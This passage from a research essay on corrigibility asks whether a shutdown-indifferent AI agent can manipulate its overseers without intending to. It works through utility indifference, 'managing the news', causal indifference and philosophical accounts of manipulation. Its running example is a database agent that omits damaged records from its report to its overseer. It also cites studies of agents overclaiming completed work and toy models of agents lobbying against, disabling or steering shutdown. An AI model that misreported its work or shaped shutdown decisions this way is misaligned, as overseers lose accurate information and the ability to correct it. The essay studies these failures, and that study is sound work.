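# Manipulation without intent and the shutdown-indifferent AI

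## The question and the background it needs

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown from the people in charge of it, and not to manipulate or deceive them. Some proposals for achieving it design the system's objective so that shutdown and continued running score the same. This is meant to leave the system nothing to gain by influencing the decision about whether to shut it down. But the system still talks to the people who make that decision, and what it says can change what they decide. The question is whether that influence can be manipulation when the system isn't trying to affect the decision.

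Suppose a company has an AI agent moving its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent can run programs, edit files and send messages, and every Friday it reports to its overseer, the person entitled to decide whether to shut it down. This week one of the agent's scripts deleted the billing address from some of the records. The overseer has no time to inspect the database and will decide from the report alone. A full report would describe the damage, name the script and say that nobody has yet checked the older accounts, and the overseer would shut the agent down. A smoother report would give the number of records moved, the tests that passed and the date when the rest will follow. Every sentence in it would be true, but it would leave out the fault, and the overseer would let the agent keep running. Under its objective, the agent is indifferent between those two decisions.

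Reports like the smooth one are common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not looked at every file in the job. About four in five of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, with 52.8% claiming a complete review and another 27.5% omitting the gap, as the smooth report does. The prompts contained no instruction or pressure to conceal anything. Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim when the agent's own record contradicts it. They chose this test partly because it requires no inference about intent, so their figures measure how often such reports occur, not why. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful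 Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar case. An agent asked to add a dropdown menu to a web page changed one form, got a clean build and reported that all changes were in place, but the page's other add and edit controls still took typed text.

### Objectives, incentives and the shutdown button

An agent's objective is the rule that scores outcomes. In mathematical models, the objective is a utility function, which gives every course of events a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. The task utility is the part of that function that scores the agent's ordinary work, which here is moving records. For a system that learns from data, the designers write a reward or a loss (an error score), and training adjusts the system to raise the reward or lower the loss.

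An incentive is weaker than an aim. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that there is an incentive for a behaviour if it increases the reward, or decreases the loss, that the system receives in training. If the people who grade reports give higher marks to cheerful ones, there is a training incentive for cheerful reports. The system may still never learn to write them, because its training was too short or its data too limited. The training objective also doesn't fully determine what a system will do, since a language model can learn manipulative ways of talking from the human text it imitates.

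In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) used the shutdown button as a modelling device to reduce the problem of correcting a powerful AI to three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They did not expect anyone to build literal buttons into real agents, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with a shutdown request of any form. In the database example, the report is the agent's action before the press, and an order from the overseer to stop is the press.

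For almost any utility function, an agent scores more by continuing to run than by stopping, so by default it has a reason to keep people from pressing its shutdown button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a chat bot whose training rewards the time a person spends talking to it. The bot can shape the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop. Soares and colleagues argued against trying to fix this problem by deducting points for manipulation, because the agent would still gain from the result and would search for ways to influence its programmers' beliefs that the written definition of deception doesn't cover. They argued that it would be better to build a system that never has the incentive to manipulate.

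Utility indifference is the best-known attempt to build a shutdown-indifferent agent, one whose objective gives it no reason to give up anything to raise or lower the chance of its own shutdown. It adds a compensating term to the agent's utility so that shutdown and continued operation have equal expected value.

The drawback is that an agent that will give up nothing to change the chance of shutdown will also give up nothing to help the overseer decide well. Suppose a full report takes ten minutes longer to write than a smooth but incomplete one, spending those ten minutes on the migration would help it slightly, and nothing in the agent's objective rewards candour. The agent then writes the smooth report. The effect on the overseer's decision is incidental influence, a change that the agent's speech causes but its objective does not reward.

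### Four conditions, and the word "attempt"

Soares and colleagues ask at least four things of a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' efforts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not "attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers".
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as the shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
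4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, and any new agent it creates must be corrigible too.

Anyone can test whether a button still works by pressing it. Checking whether an agent has attempted something is harder, because an attempt requires an aim. A dinner guest who knocks over a vase while reaching for the salt has not attempted to break the vase. Carey and Everitt italicize "attempt" when they quote the condition on manipulation. They remark that corrigibility is therefore partly about the agent's intentions, so a direct formal version would probably need a formal account of intent. Later versions of the shutdown problem use similar verbs. Thorstad quotes one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the agent must not "try" to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.

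In their mathematics, Soares and colleagues replace the condition on attempts with one on incentives. They require that the utility function not *incentivize* the agent to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. The substitution is understandable, since incentives can be calculated, but it assumes that an agent with no incentive to influence the button will not attempt to, and that the absence of attempts is all the overseer needs.

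Carey and Everitt doubt the last part. They instead define a condition called vigilance, which an overseer meets by requesting shutdown whenever, given the available information, letting the system continue is worse than stopping it. Whether an agent secures vigilance depends on its behaviour and the consequences, so one can test for it without looking inside the agent. They also note that existing indifference methods do not give the agent a reason to inform the human properly. In its survey of earlier work, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) accordingly lists keeping a human informed enough to request shutdown as a separate requirement from shutting down on request. The smooth report fails that requirement, whatever the failure is called.

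### Kinds of influence and kinds of intent

Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by giving relevant reasons that the person can assess. The full report does this, even though it leads to the agent's own shutdown. Carroll and colleagues, following the philosopher Allen Wood, define coercion as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one. The agent would be coercing the overseer if it encrypted the only backup and offered the key in return for another month of running, but this would not impair the overseer's judgement. Most writers agree that deception involves intending to give someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false.

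Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reports that writers typically distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, and that some treat deception as a special case of it. But not every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation. Dressing well for an interview, for example, is neither a reason nor a threat, and few people would call it manipulative.

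Someone can manipulate another person by saying only true things. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and does it by talking about recent crashes, all of them real. The smooth report likewise works by selecting which facts to present. But an agent can also lower the chance that someone will press the shutdown button without manipulating anybody. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible. Its programmers see this and, with good reason, become more confident in the agent.

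Recent definitions of manipulation in AI research tend to include an aim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone "in order to achieve a goal" without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes it as "deliberately" circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. Neither definition easily fits the smooth report if the agent wrote it only to save ten minutes.

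Whose aim, though? Three candidates are easy to run together:

- **The designer's intent.** The people who build a system may want it to have a certain effect on its users. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) sets out the reading on which talk of manipulative algorithms is loose talk about these people.
- **The user's intent.** Someone else may use the system to work on a third party. If a project manager tells the database agent to keep bad news out of the Friday report, so that the project survives, the manager is manipulating the overseer, and the agent's indifference to shutdown makes no difference to that.
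- **The system's intent.** This is the AI's own aim at an outcome. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this is no claim about machine minds or moral status, and that it does not relieve designers of responsibility.

The puzzle concerns the system's intent. In the plain version of the database example, the designers want honest reports and nobody has pressured the agent, but the overseer still makes a decision that a fuller report would have reversed.

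*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives a usable test for system intent, taken from work by Ward and colleagues. An agent acts for the sake of an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. This definition depends on the agent's choices, not its inner experience. Deception on this account requires intent, so accidentally misleading someone does not count. (The same work then assesses intent "at the design level", by what an algorithm's structure is for, which shifts the focus back towards the designer.) In the case of the Friday report, a shutdown-indifferent agent that wants to save ten minutes would write the same smooth report even if the overseer were certain to let it continue, so by this test it did not intend to stay running.

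### The puzzle

The argument that gives the subject its shape is short:

1. Manipulation requires an intention to influence.
2. A shutdown-indifferent agent has no intention about its shutdown.
3. So a shutdown-indifferent agent cannot manipulate its overseers about shutdown.

If the argument works, designers can make an agent satisfy the ban on attempted manipulation, at least where shutdown is concerned, with one adjustment to the objective that makes it indifferent. The agent would satisfy the ban even if its reports badly misled the people reading them.

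Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires an intention. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) holds that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which no one can identify in many cases of algorithmic curation, where software selects the posts and advertisements a person sees. Graff concludes that manipulation is the wrong diagnosis in these cases and that people's unease about online influence needs a different explanation. Others keep the diagnosis but loosen the requirement, so that it is enough to be reckless about one's methods or not to care whether they give the other person any reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some would say that a machine without intent manipulates in a looser sense, or exerts an influence that is only "manipulation-like".

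The premise about the indifferent agent has better technical support. Carey and Everitt cite results on which indifference methods remove the intent to influence the shutdown instruction, under one formal definition of intent. But Soares and colleagues found that their own version of utility indifference can still give an agent reasons to cause the shutdown button to be pressed, or to prevent it, when a press is correlated with bad or good news about the agent's task. Proofs about the utility function in a model also don't establish what a trained network aims at, which has to be tested by experiment.

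The conclusion does not follow from the two premises, because "an intention to influence" is ambiguous. It could mean an intention to influence the person in some way, or an intention to influence this particular decision. Suppose the database agent's objective rewards it when the overseer approves more server time, and the agent leaves out the fault so that the overseer will think the migration is going well and approve the request. The same test applies here. If approval were guaranteed, the agent would have no reason to leave out the fault. So it intends to influence the overseer by creating a particular false impression, although it is indifferent to whether the overseer shuts it down. That false impression then also determines the overseer's decision about shutdown.

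A defender of the argument can answer that this agent manipulated the overseer about servers, and that the effect on shutdown was a by-product. This answer saves the conclusion by reading "about shutdown" very narrowly. The overseer must still decide about shutdown with a false picture of the project that the agent gave them on purpose.

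## Mathematical models of what shutdown indifference removes and what it leaves

Working through the three-step model of Soares and colleagues by hand shows which influence an indifferent objective rules out and which it permits. The agent takes an action a1 before the programmers decide whether to press the shutdown button, and an action a2 afterwards. Between the two, it makes an observation that shows whether they pressed the button and may include other news. The agent assigns a probability to each observation given a1, so the chance of a press can depend on a1. In the database example, a1 is the choice of report and a2 is either more migration work or an orderly stop.

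### Balancing shutdown against continued work

The designers start with the task utility, U_N, and a second function, U_S, which rewards the agent for shutting down properly. The simplest way to combine them is to apply U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. But the agent can then compare the two cases. If U_S assigns too little utility, the agent will accept a worse result at its task to make a press less likely. If U_S assigns too much, the agent will accept a worse result to make a press more likely, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do this by causing harm until its programmers press the button.

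A simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) illustrates how narrow the balance is. A perfectly informed agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps, earning 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. If the agent leaves them alone, the people in this toy world press a button at the end of step six that makes each new petrol car worth −2. In any step, the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare resources to lobby for a later or earlier press. The uncorrected agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to do so, and with enough power it put off the press for the factory's whole life. Holtman then adjusted the reward for electric cars built after the press. At one level of lobbying power, a reward of 2.0 stopped the lobbying, but at 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

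Designers can't expect to guess that number in advance. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong first proposed, has the agent compute it instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives U_N if there is no press and U_S + f(a1) if there is one, where

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

E is the expected value, the vertical bar means "given that", and a1 after the semicolon is the first action taken. The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Since f depends only on the first action, it adds the same amount to the utility of every possible second action and doesn't change their ranking. After a press, the agent therefore takes the action with the highest utility under U_S, which is to shut down.

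The main result, Theorem 4 in the paper, takes only a few lines to prove. The quantity v(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] is the task value of a first action a1 given that no press follows.

1. If there is no press, the agent's expected utility is v(a1), because U_N is all it receives.
2. If there is a press, its expected utility is E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1). The two U_S terms cancel and leave v(a1) again.
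3. If the chance of a press is p, the overall expected utility is p × v(a1) + (1 − p) × v(a1), which is v(a1).

The probability p no longer appears, so the agent ranks its first actions by v(a1) alone. It will not give up any task value to make a press more or less likely. When Holtman gave the factory agent a correction of this kind, the agent did not lobby in either direction at any level of lobbying power in the simulation.

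In that factory, however, the agent made one fewer car each time it lobbied, and the theorem also concerns influence for which the agent has to give something up. Neither result covers influence that requires no such sacrifice, or that comes with something the agent wants for other reasons.

### Two reports and a swap

Suppose the full Friday report has a task value of 10.0 and the smooth, incomplete one has a value of 10.1, because the full report takes longer to write. Suppose also that the overseer will shut the agent down with probability 0.6 after the full report and 0.1 after the incomplete one. For comparison, take an ordinary agent with the same task utility that gets 0 if the overseer shuts it down.

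Swapping the two probabilities and changing nothing else shows what each agent is responding to. The swap might represent, for instance, an overseer who finds frankness reassuring and thin reports suspicious.

| | Full report | Incomplete report | Agent sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown, original | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
| Indifferent agent's score | 10.0 | 10.1 | Incomplete |
| Ordinary agent's score | 4.0 | 9.09 | Incomplete |
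| Chance of shutdown, swapped | 0.1 | 0.6 | |
| Indifferent agent's score | 10.0 | 10.1 | Incomplete |
| Ordinary agent's score | 9.0 | 4.04 | Full |

Before the swap, both agents send the incomplete report, which cuts the chance of shutdown by 50 percentage points. An overseer who saw only the reports could not tell the agents apart. After the swap, the ordinary agent changes its report and the indifferent agent does not, even though the incomplete report now makes its own shutdown six times as likely. The indifferent agent sends that report both times to gain the extra 0.1, with no aim regarding shutdown, so its effect on the overseer is incidental influence.

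The swap also detects the ordinary agent's motive to stay running, which the guaranteed-outcome test from Ward and colleagues, in its simple form, would miss here. If continued running were guaranteed, the agent would still prefer 10.1 to 10.0 and send the same incomplete report, so by that test it did not intend to stay running either. This is because the guarantee removes only the larger of the agent's two reasons for sending the report.

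Indifference still makes candour easier to obtain in this case. The ordinary agent would send the incomplete report even if doing so lowered the task value to 4.5, since 0.9 × 4.5 is still more than 4.0. The indifferent agent would switch to the full report as soon as the incomplete one was worth less than 10.0. Designers could therefore get the full report from the indifferent agent with any bonus for disclosing faults that was larger than 0.1. The ordinary agent would need a bonus of more than 5.09, given whether or not the overseer then shut it down. The ordinary agent would also have a strong reason to look for reports that earned the bonus without alarming anyone. The indifferent agent has no such reason, although it might still look for a quicker way to earn the bonus.

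### Side effects and ties

Holtman's factory simulation also shows influence as a side effect of the task, in a cruder form. In one set of runs, the corrected agent could press the button itself at the third time step or permanently disable it, and either act would multiply that step's car production by some factor. The agent left the button alone when the factor was 0.99 and always interfered when it was 1.01. Holtman's simulator lists every course of action that is equally good for the agent, and in the second case it listed both pressing the button and disabling it. The agent interfered to gain the extra one per cent of cars and had no preference about what happened to the button. The incomplete report, at 10.1 against 10.0, is the same kind of side effect produced with words.

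With a factor of exactly 1.00, pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone all had equal value. Theorem 4 does not cover ties like this one. If two reports have the same task value, something other than the objective must determine which one the agent sends. In a trained system, that could be a habit of phrasing learned from human text. Holtman's basic definition of the agent does not specify how it breaks ties. The proofs need a definite rule, so Holtman suggests taking the shortest of the tied command sequences, or the first alphabetically if several are equally short. That is harmless in a proof, but an agent that chose among equally valued reports this way would tend to send the one that leaves something out.

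Holtman's remedy for side effects and ties is to make sure that tampering with the button always uses up some of the agent's resources. The agent might be allowed to keep working only while a control centre sends it freshly signed permission messages. To disable this kind of button, it would have to break the encryption or steal the key, which would take resources it could put to better use elsewhere. The remedy suits hardware, but it is hard to see how it would carry over to reports. An agent can influence readers by leaving out the older accounts and the damage, and this saves it the work of checking and describing them, whereas the remedy requires influence to use up resources.

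Holtman acknowledges that the correction can leave some pressure on the people at the button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* lists six conditions for a corrigible agent, five of them from Soares and colleagues, and an agent can provably satisfy all six and still do some "lobbying for other reasons". A companion paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), replaces the button with a terminal through which people can upload a new reward function at any time. Holtman claims there that the correction suppresses the incentive to manipulate these people "partially, and sometimes fully".

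Holtman proves that, under some conditions on how engineers build the terminal, the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. This is good in that the agent has no reason to take control of the terminal. But this part of its objective also gives it no reason to warn the people at the terminal that somebody else is deceiving them.

### Managing the news

Utility indifference has another flaw, which, unlike side effects and ties, gives the agent an aim regarding the button. The agent maximises E[U_N | no press; a1], an average over only the cases in which no press occurs. If it can influence which cases those are, it can raise the average without improving anything.

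Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. The agent's task utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the toss, whether the button is pressed doesn't depend on the coin, so the expected value given no press is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the probability of heads given no press is 1 and the expected value is 10. The agent builds the arm even though it doesn't make heads more likely. The arm only removes the tails cases from the average, and the correction term gives the agent as much utility for those cases as for the heads cases.

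Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of a theory of rational choice. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment and mathematics wiki Arbital, describes the same flaw in a simpler design, in which the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25%. This agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

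An agent with no physical access to the shutdown button can still influence the people who have access. It could commit to doing damage whenever its task goes badly, so that they shut it down in those cases. If it expected them to shut it down after what it regards as very good news, it would have an incentive to change them so that they no longer reacted that way.

A variation on the database example, again with made-up numbers, shows how this could affect a report. On Monday, before it knows how the week will go, the agent decides whether Friday's report will include an automatic count of damaged records. Half of all weeks go well, with a task value of 10, and half go badly, with a task value of 2. If the report includes the count, the overseer shuts the agent down in exactly the bad weeks. If it doesn't, the overseer's decision doesn't depend on how the week went. The average task value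 over cases without a shutdown is then 10 with the count and 6 without it. The agent therefore reports the damage candidly, but it does so because the shutdowns remove the bad weeks from its average.

Suppose the task utility is flawed and rewards only speed. The weeks worth 10 are those when a script rushes through the records and damages them. If the report includes the count, the overseer shuts the agent down in those weeks, and the average over the remaining cases is 2. If the report omits the count, the average is still 6. The agent therefore omits it, and would give up almost 4 points of task value to do so. In this example, utility indifference gives the agent a positive reason to conceal faults that the flawed objective scores as successes, which are the faults overseers most need to hear about.

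This is a real incentive rather than incidental influence, because the agent gains by affecting the overseer's decision. If the arm pressed the button on heads instead, it would be worth 0 to the coin agent, which would not build it. If a device that pressed on tails were already in place, the agent would not need another. So the agent aims to influence the circumstances in which it is shut down, even though it is indifferent to whether it is shut down. The claim that a shutdown-indifferent agent has no intention about its shutdown is therefore false for agents of this design.

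### Causal indifference

Soares and colleagues suspected that a different kind of reasoning about the button might cure the agent of managing the news. Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, is a proposal along these lines. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

E[U_N | do(no request)] + E[U_S | do(request)].

The "do" stands for an intervention, in which the agent imagines that someone sets the instruction by hand, leaving everything before it unchanged. Setting the button by hand gives no evidence about the coin, although learning that nobody pressed it can. The arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, so the agent has no reason to build it. In causal-model terms, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the instruction.

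The second term in the formula also fixes a separate problem with utility indifference. Soares and colleagues imagined a utility-indifferent agent writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. They proved that it would not accept even the smallest loss of task value to make the machinery stop on command, however low U_S scored machinery that kept going. Any drop in the agent's expected utility after a button press would raise its compensation by the same amount. A causally indifferent agent has to plan for a world in which the request comes, so it keeps itself and anything it builds able to stop. The Arbital article suggests that such an agent might misjudge the actual world because it ignores real correlations between the button and everything else, but the article gives no worked example.

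The change is smaller for reports. In the version with the count of damaged records, including the count and omitting it now both score 6 under either task utility, so the agent no longer has a reason to conceal or reveal the damage. Nothing changes in the original Friday example. If the instruction is to continue, the incomplete report is worth 10.1 and the full report is worth 10.0, and neither affects how well the agent shuts down if told to.

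### An agent that manipulates and then obeys

Carey and Everitt's Example 25 is a model in which this gap harms the human. The agent first decides whether to manipulate a human operator and then whether to shut down. The operator is equally likely to want a shutdown or not. Without manipulation, the operator asks for a shutdown exactly when they want one. If the agent manipulates them, an operator who wants a shutdown may fail to ask. Manipulating is the better first action for the agent for any positive values of the two constants in the task reward.

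Under both utility indifference and causal indifference, the AI chooses to manipulate the operator and then follow whatever instruction the operator gives. The human's utility is −4 when the operator wanted a shutdown and the manipulation prevented the request, and −1/4 on average over all cases. Carey and Everitt set zero as the neutral level and call a plan beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least zero. This plan is therefore not beneficial, and it is worse for the human than shutting down.

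The agent in this example never disobeys, so it would pass a test that checked only whether it stopped when told to. The problem is that the operator does not tell it to stop, and neither indifference method penalises the agent for that.

In Example 25, "manipulate" is a label for one of two options, with a stipulated effect on the operator's request. The model does not describe how the agent changes the operator's mind, and the mathematics would be the same if the option were labeled "send a careless report". The example therefore proves that an agent with an indifferent objective can choose an action that keeps people from asking for a shutdown they want. The model assumes, but does not show, that such an action counts as manipulation when the agent does not aim to prevent the request.

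### Vigilance as an assumption

The operator in Example 25 is not vigilant. In symbols, vigilance requires an overseer to request a shutdown whenever

E[U | information] < E[U if the agent shuts down | information].

Here U is the human's own utility, and the information is whatever the overseer has when deciding. The expected values depend on the agent's actual behavior, not on the overseer's beliefs about it. If the agent sends smooth reports whatever has happened, an overseer who takes one at face value can fail the condition even while reasoning correctly from its contents.

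Vigilance is also a weaker condition than it may sound. Suppose the agent sends the same smooth report every week. Letting it continue is worth 1 to the overseer in a normal week and −4 in a week with damaged records, and stopping it is worth 0. If damage occurs in three weeks out of ten, continuing is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 on average, so a vigilant overseer shuts the agent down despite the smooth report. If damage occurs in one week out of ten, continuing is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, so a vigilant overseer lets the agent run, even in the week when records are damaged and a full report would have led to a shutdown. An overseer with no information can also be vigilant by always requesting a shutdown. As Carey and Everitt remark, better information lets people stay vigilant with fewer requests.

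Carey and Everitt also prove two positive results about indifference. Proposition 16 gives conditions under which utility indifference produces an agent that keeps its overseer vigilant, obeys the requests that actually arise and is safe to stop. Proposition 17 does the same for causal indifference, except that the agent also obeys requests that would not otherwise have arisen. Carey and Everitt call the combination of these properties shutdown instructability. On their own, the conclusions sound like a guarantee against harmful influence.

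The guarantee depends on the first condition in each proposition. For utility indifference, every plan whose first action is best for the task, given no shutdown request, must ensure vigilance. For causal indifference, the optimal plans must ensure vigilance and leave the agent safe to stop. Carey and Everitt call this a bridging assumption. They prove that if indifference already ensures vigilance, the other desired properties follow under the remaining conditions. The assumption fails in Example 25, and in the Friday report whenever damage is common enough that the overseer should stop the agent but doesn't.

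Designers could instead require vigilance directly, by having the agent maximise its reward only over plans that are certain to keep the overseer vigilant, obey shutdown requests and leave the agent safe to stop. Carey and Everitt prove that this works if such a plan exists. But whether an overseer is vigilant depends on what is truly good for them, and designers who could specify that would have much less need for a shutdown instruction. Carey and Everitt therefore look to approximations, such as using AI advisers to debate a plan's merits or training an agent to describe the consequences of its plans in detail.

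### Thornley's alternative, and Thorstad's narrower problem

Methods other than utility indifference can also remove an agent's motive for interfering with its shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about which patterns of preference lead agents to try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button. Two of them rely on completeness, the assumption that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If an agent is exactly indifferent between two prospects, the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it.

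Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If each run can yield zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. An agent with complete and consistent preferences can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and so has a motive to influence the shutdown button.

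Utility indifference avoids this result by letting the agent's preference between two prospects depend on what other options are available. Thornley thinks this has some promise but notes the failures that Soares and colleagues found. He explores giving up completeness instead. The agent would then have no preference between a short run and a long one, and adding a fact to either run would not create a preference.

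Thornley's claims about manipulation concern attempts to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, including talking people out of pressing it "with misleading arguments". Thornley doubts that developers could rule out such attempts by training an agent to dislike manipulating the button. The agent might learn to avoid only the particular tricks from training, especially as there seems to be no simple formula for what counts as manipulating the button. Or it might learn a general aversion too weak to outweigh a large enough gain.

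Thorstad describes a training method that Carissa Cullen and colleagues developed from Thornley's work. Their agents move around small grid worlds, collecting coins and sometimes pressing a button that makes the run longer. The training is meant to produce an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It should choose at random among the available lengths and collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length results. Thorstad reports that the training succeeded in these worlds, but objects that such agents forgo benefits of running longer.

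In the Friday report example, the preference condition has the same gap as utility indifference. For any given length of run, the incomplete report saves time and is worth slightly more, so the agent prefers it. But the measure that Cullen and colleagues use for random choice among lengths is highest when every length is equally likely. With two possible lengths, the full report would score 0.97 and the incomplete one 0.47, because a 0.6 chance of shutdown is closer to even odds than a 0.1 chance. The measure favours the full report here, but it would equally favour a misleading report that brought the odds closer to even.

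Thorstad restates the shutdown problem as three conditions. In specified circumstances, the agent must shut down on request and must not try to prevent requests, and it must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad places the ban on manipulating or deceiving the programmers outside the scope of the discussion, along with the repair of safety measures. Thorstad also drops the requirement not to cause shutdown requests, since an agent heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage one. The indifferent agent that sends the incomplete report can meet all three conditions, because it would stop if asked, is not trying to prevent the request, and moves records competently.

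Thorstad argues that people who worry about shutdown often overlook the evidence a shutdown request gives the agent. If people urgently ask it to stop, their request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent with some concern for human preferences would take that into account. This may well be right about agents that have received a request, but the incomplete report leaves the overseer with no apparent reason to make one.

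## Arguments from cases on whether manipulation needs an intention

Carey and Everitt's model can't settle whether the word "manipulate" fits an agent with no aim regarding the shutdown request. Philosophers usually approach such questions by describing cases, asking whether each is manipulation, and revising a definition until it matches the answers most people would give.

Three versions of the Friday report are useful test cases. In each, the agent is shutdown-indifferent, and the overseer lets it keep running because of what it wrote.

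- The incomplete report: the agent knows about the deleted billing addresses but leaves them out to save ten minutes.
- The true argument: the overseer asks what it would cost to stop the migration today. The agent replies, correctly, that two thousand customers would get no invoices this month. It replies because answering the overseer's questions is part of its task.
- The chance phrasing: the agent describes the damage in full. It has two accurate and equally long ways to finish, "most of the records are intact" and "some of the records are damaged". An arbitrary tie-break picks the first, which happens to reassure the overseer.

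### Leading someone astray

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts with eight cases that look like manipulation but seem to have little in common. In one, a swindler poses as a police officer. In another, a man sulks until his friend gives in. In a third, students supposedly got the psychologist B. F. Skinner to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. In the leading case, Shakespeare's Iago feeds Othello misleading evidence until Othello believes his wife is unfaithful and kills her.

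Noggle's explanation is that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their situation. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. A person acts manipulatively when they try to make someone fall short of these ideals, and later writers call this the trickery account. The philosopher Michael Klenk writes in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) that Noggle revised the account in 2020, mainly to cover cases of pressure, so that the manipulator intends to induce a mistake.

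Noggle judges influence by the ideals the influencer holds for the other person. This keeps manipulation parallel with lying, since a person who asserts what they believe to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Noggle also wanted people to be able to tell when they are manipulating, because there is little point in forbidding something that people can't recognise themselves doing. Sincere influence is therefore never manipulative. A racist who stirs up fears he thinks are warranted does something very wrong, but on this account he does not manipulate anyone.

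One of the eight cases is similar to the incomplete report. A charity collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries. Noggle counts the intentional omission of relevant information as manipulation. But the charity leaves out the overheads so that donors won't think about them, whereas the database agent leaves out the damage so that it can get back to work. The agent may foresee that the overseer will be misled, but Noggle's definition requires an attempt to bring that about.

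The definition also requires a manipulator to have several specific beliefs and expectations. Noggle says that to decide whether Smith manipulates Jones into anger, one would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. There may be no fact about what a software agent thinks its overseer should feel or attend to. If an agent learned to write reports by imitating human ones and has no view about what overseers ought to know, it can't intend to make an overseer fall short of that standard. Klenk regards this as a defect in the trickery account, which would not count a system with no intentions, or with opaque ones, as manipulative, however manipulative its behaviour seemed.

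### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, start from the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook profile data to target voters. They define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They count an influence as covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. They add that, strictly speaking, a manipulator succeeds only if the target stays unaware.

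It is less clear what the manipulator has to intend. People normally target and exploit things on purpose, which suggests that a manipulator needs an aim. But the overseer who reads an incomplete report is also unaware of what is shaping the decision and could not easily find out, whatever the agent was trying to do. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, notes that a definition based on successful hiding leaves open whether unintended influence could count, and thinks it should not.

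Klenk's main objection is that manipulation can happen openly. In a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, someone drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, hoping that a relapse will cost the rival a promotion, and makes no secret of it. Not everyone will accept both cases, and a defender could call the father's behaviour coercion. Klenk's second objection doesn't depend on these cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride stops being a manipulator as soon as the customer notices, so whether he acted manipulatively depends on how alert the customer was. If the same requirement applied to an agent's reports, a company could reduce manipulation by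 telling its overseers to read more suspiciously, without changing the agent.

### Asking for less than a plan to mislead

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish two requirements that people often conflate when discussing intention. The general requirement is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions and act on them. The specific requirement is that the manipulator must have a particular intention, such as, in Noggle's account, the intention to lead someone astray.

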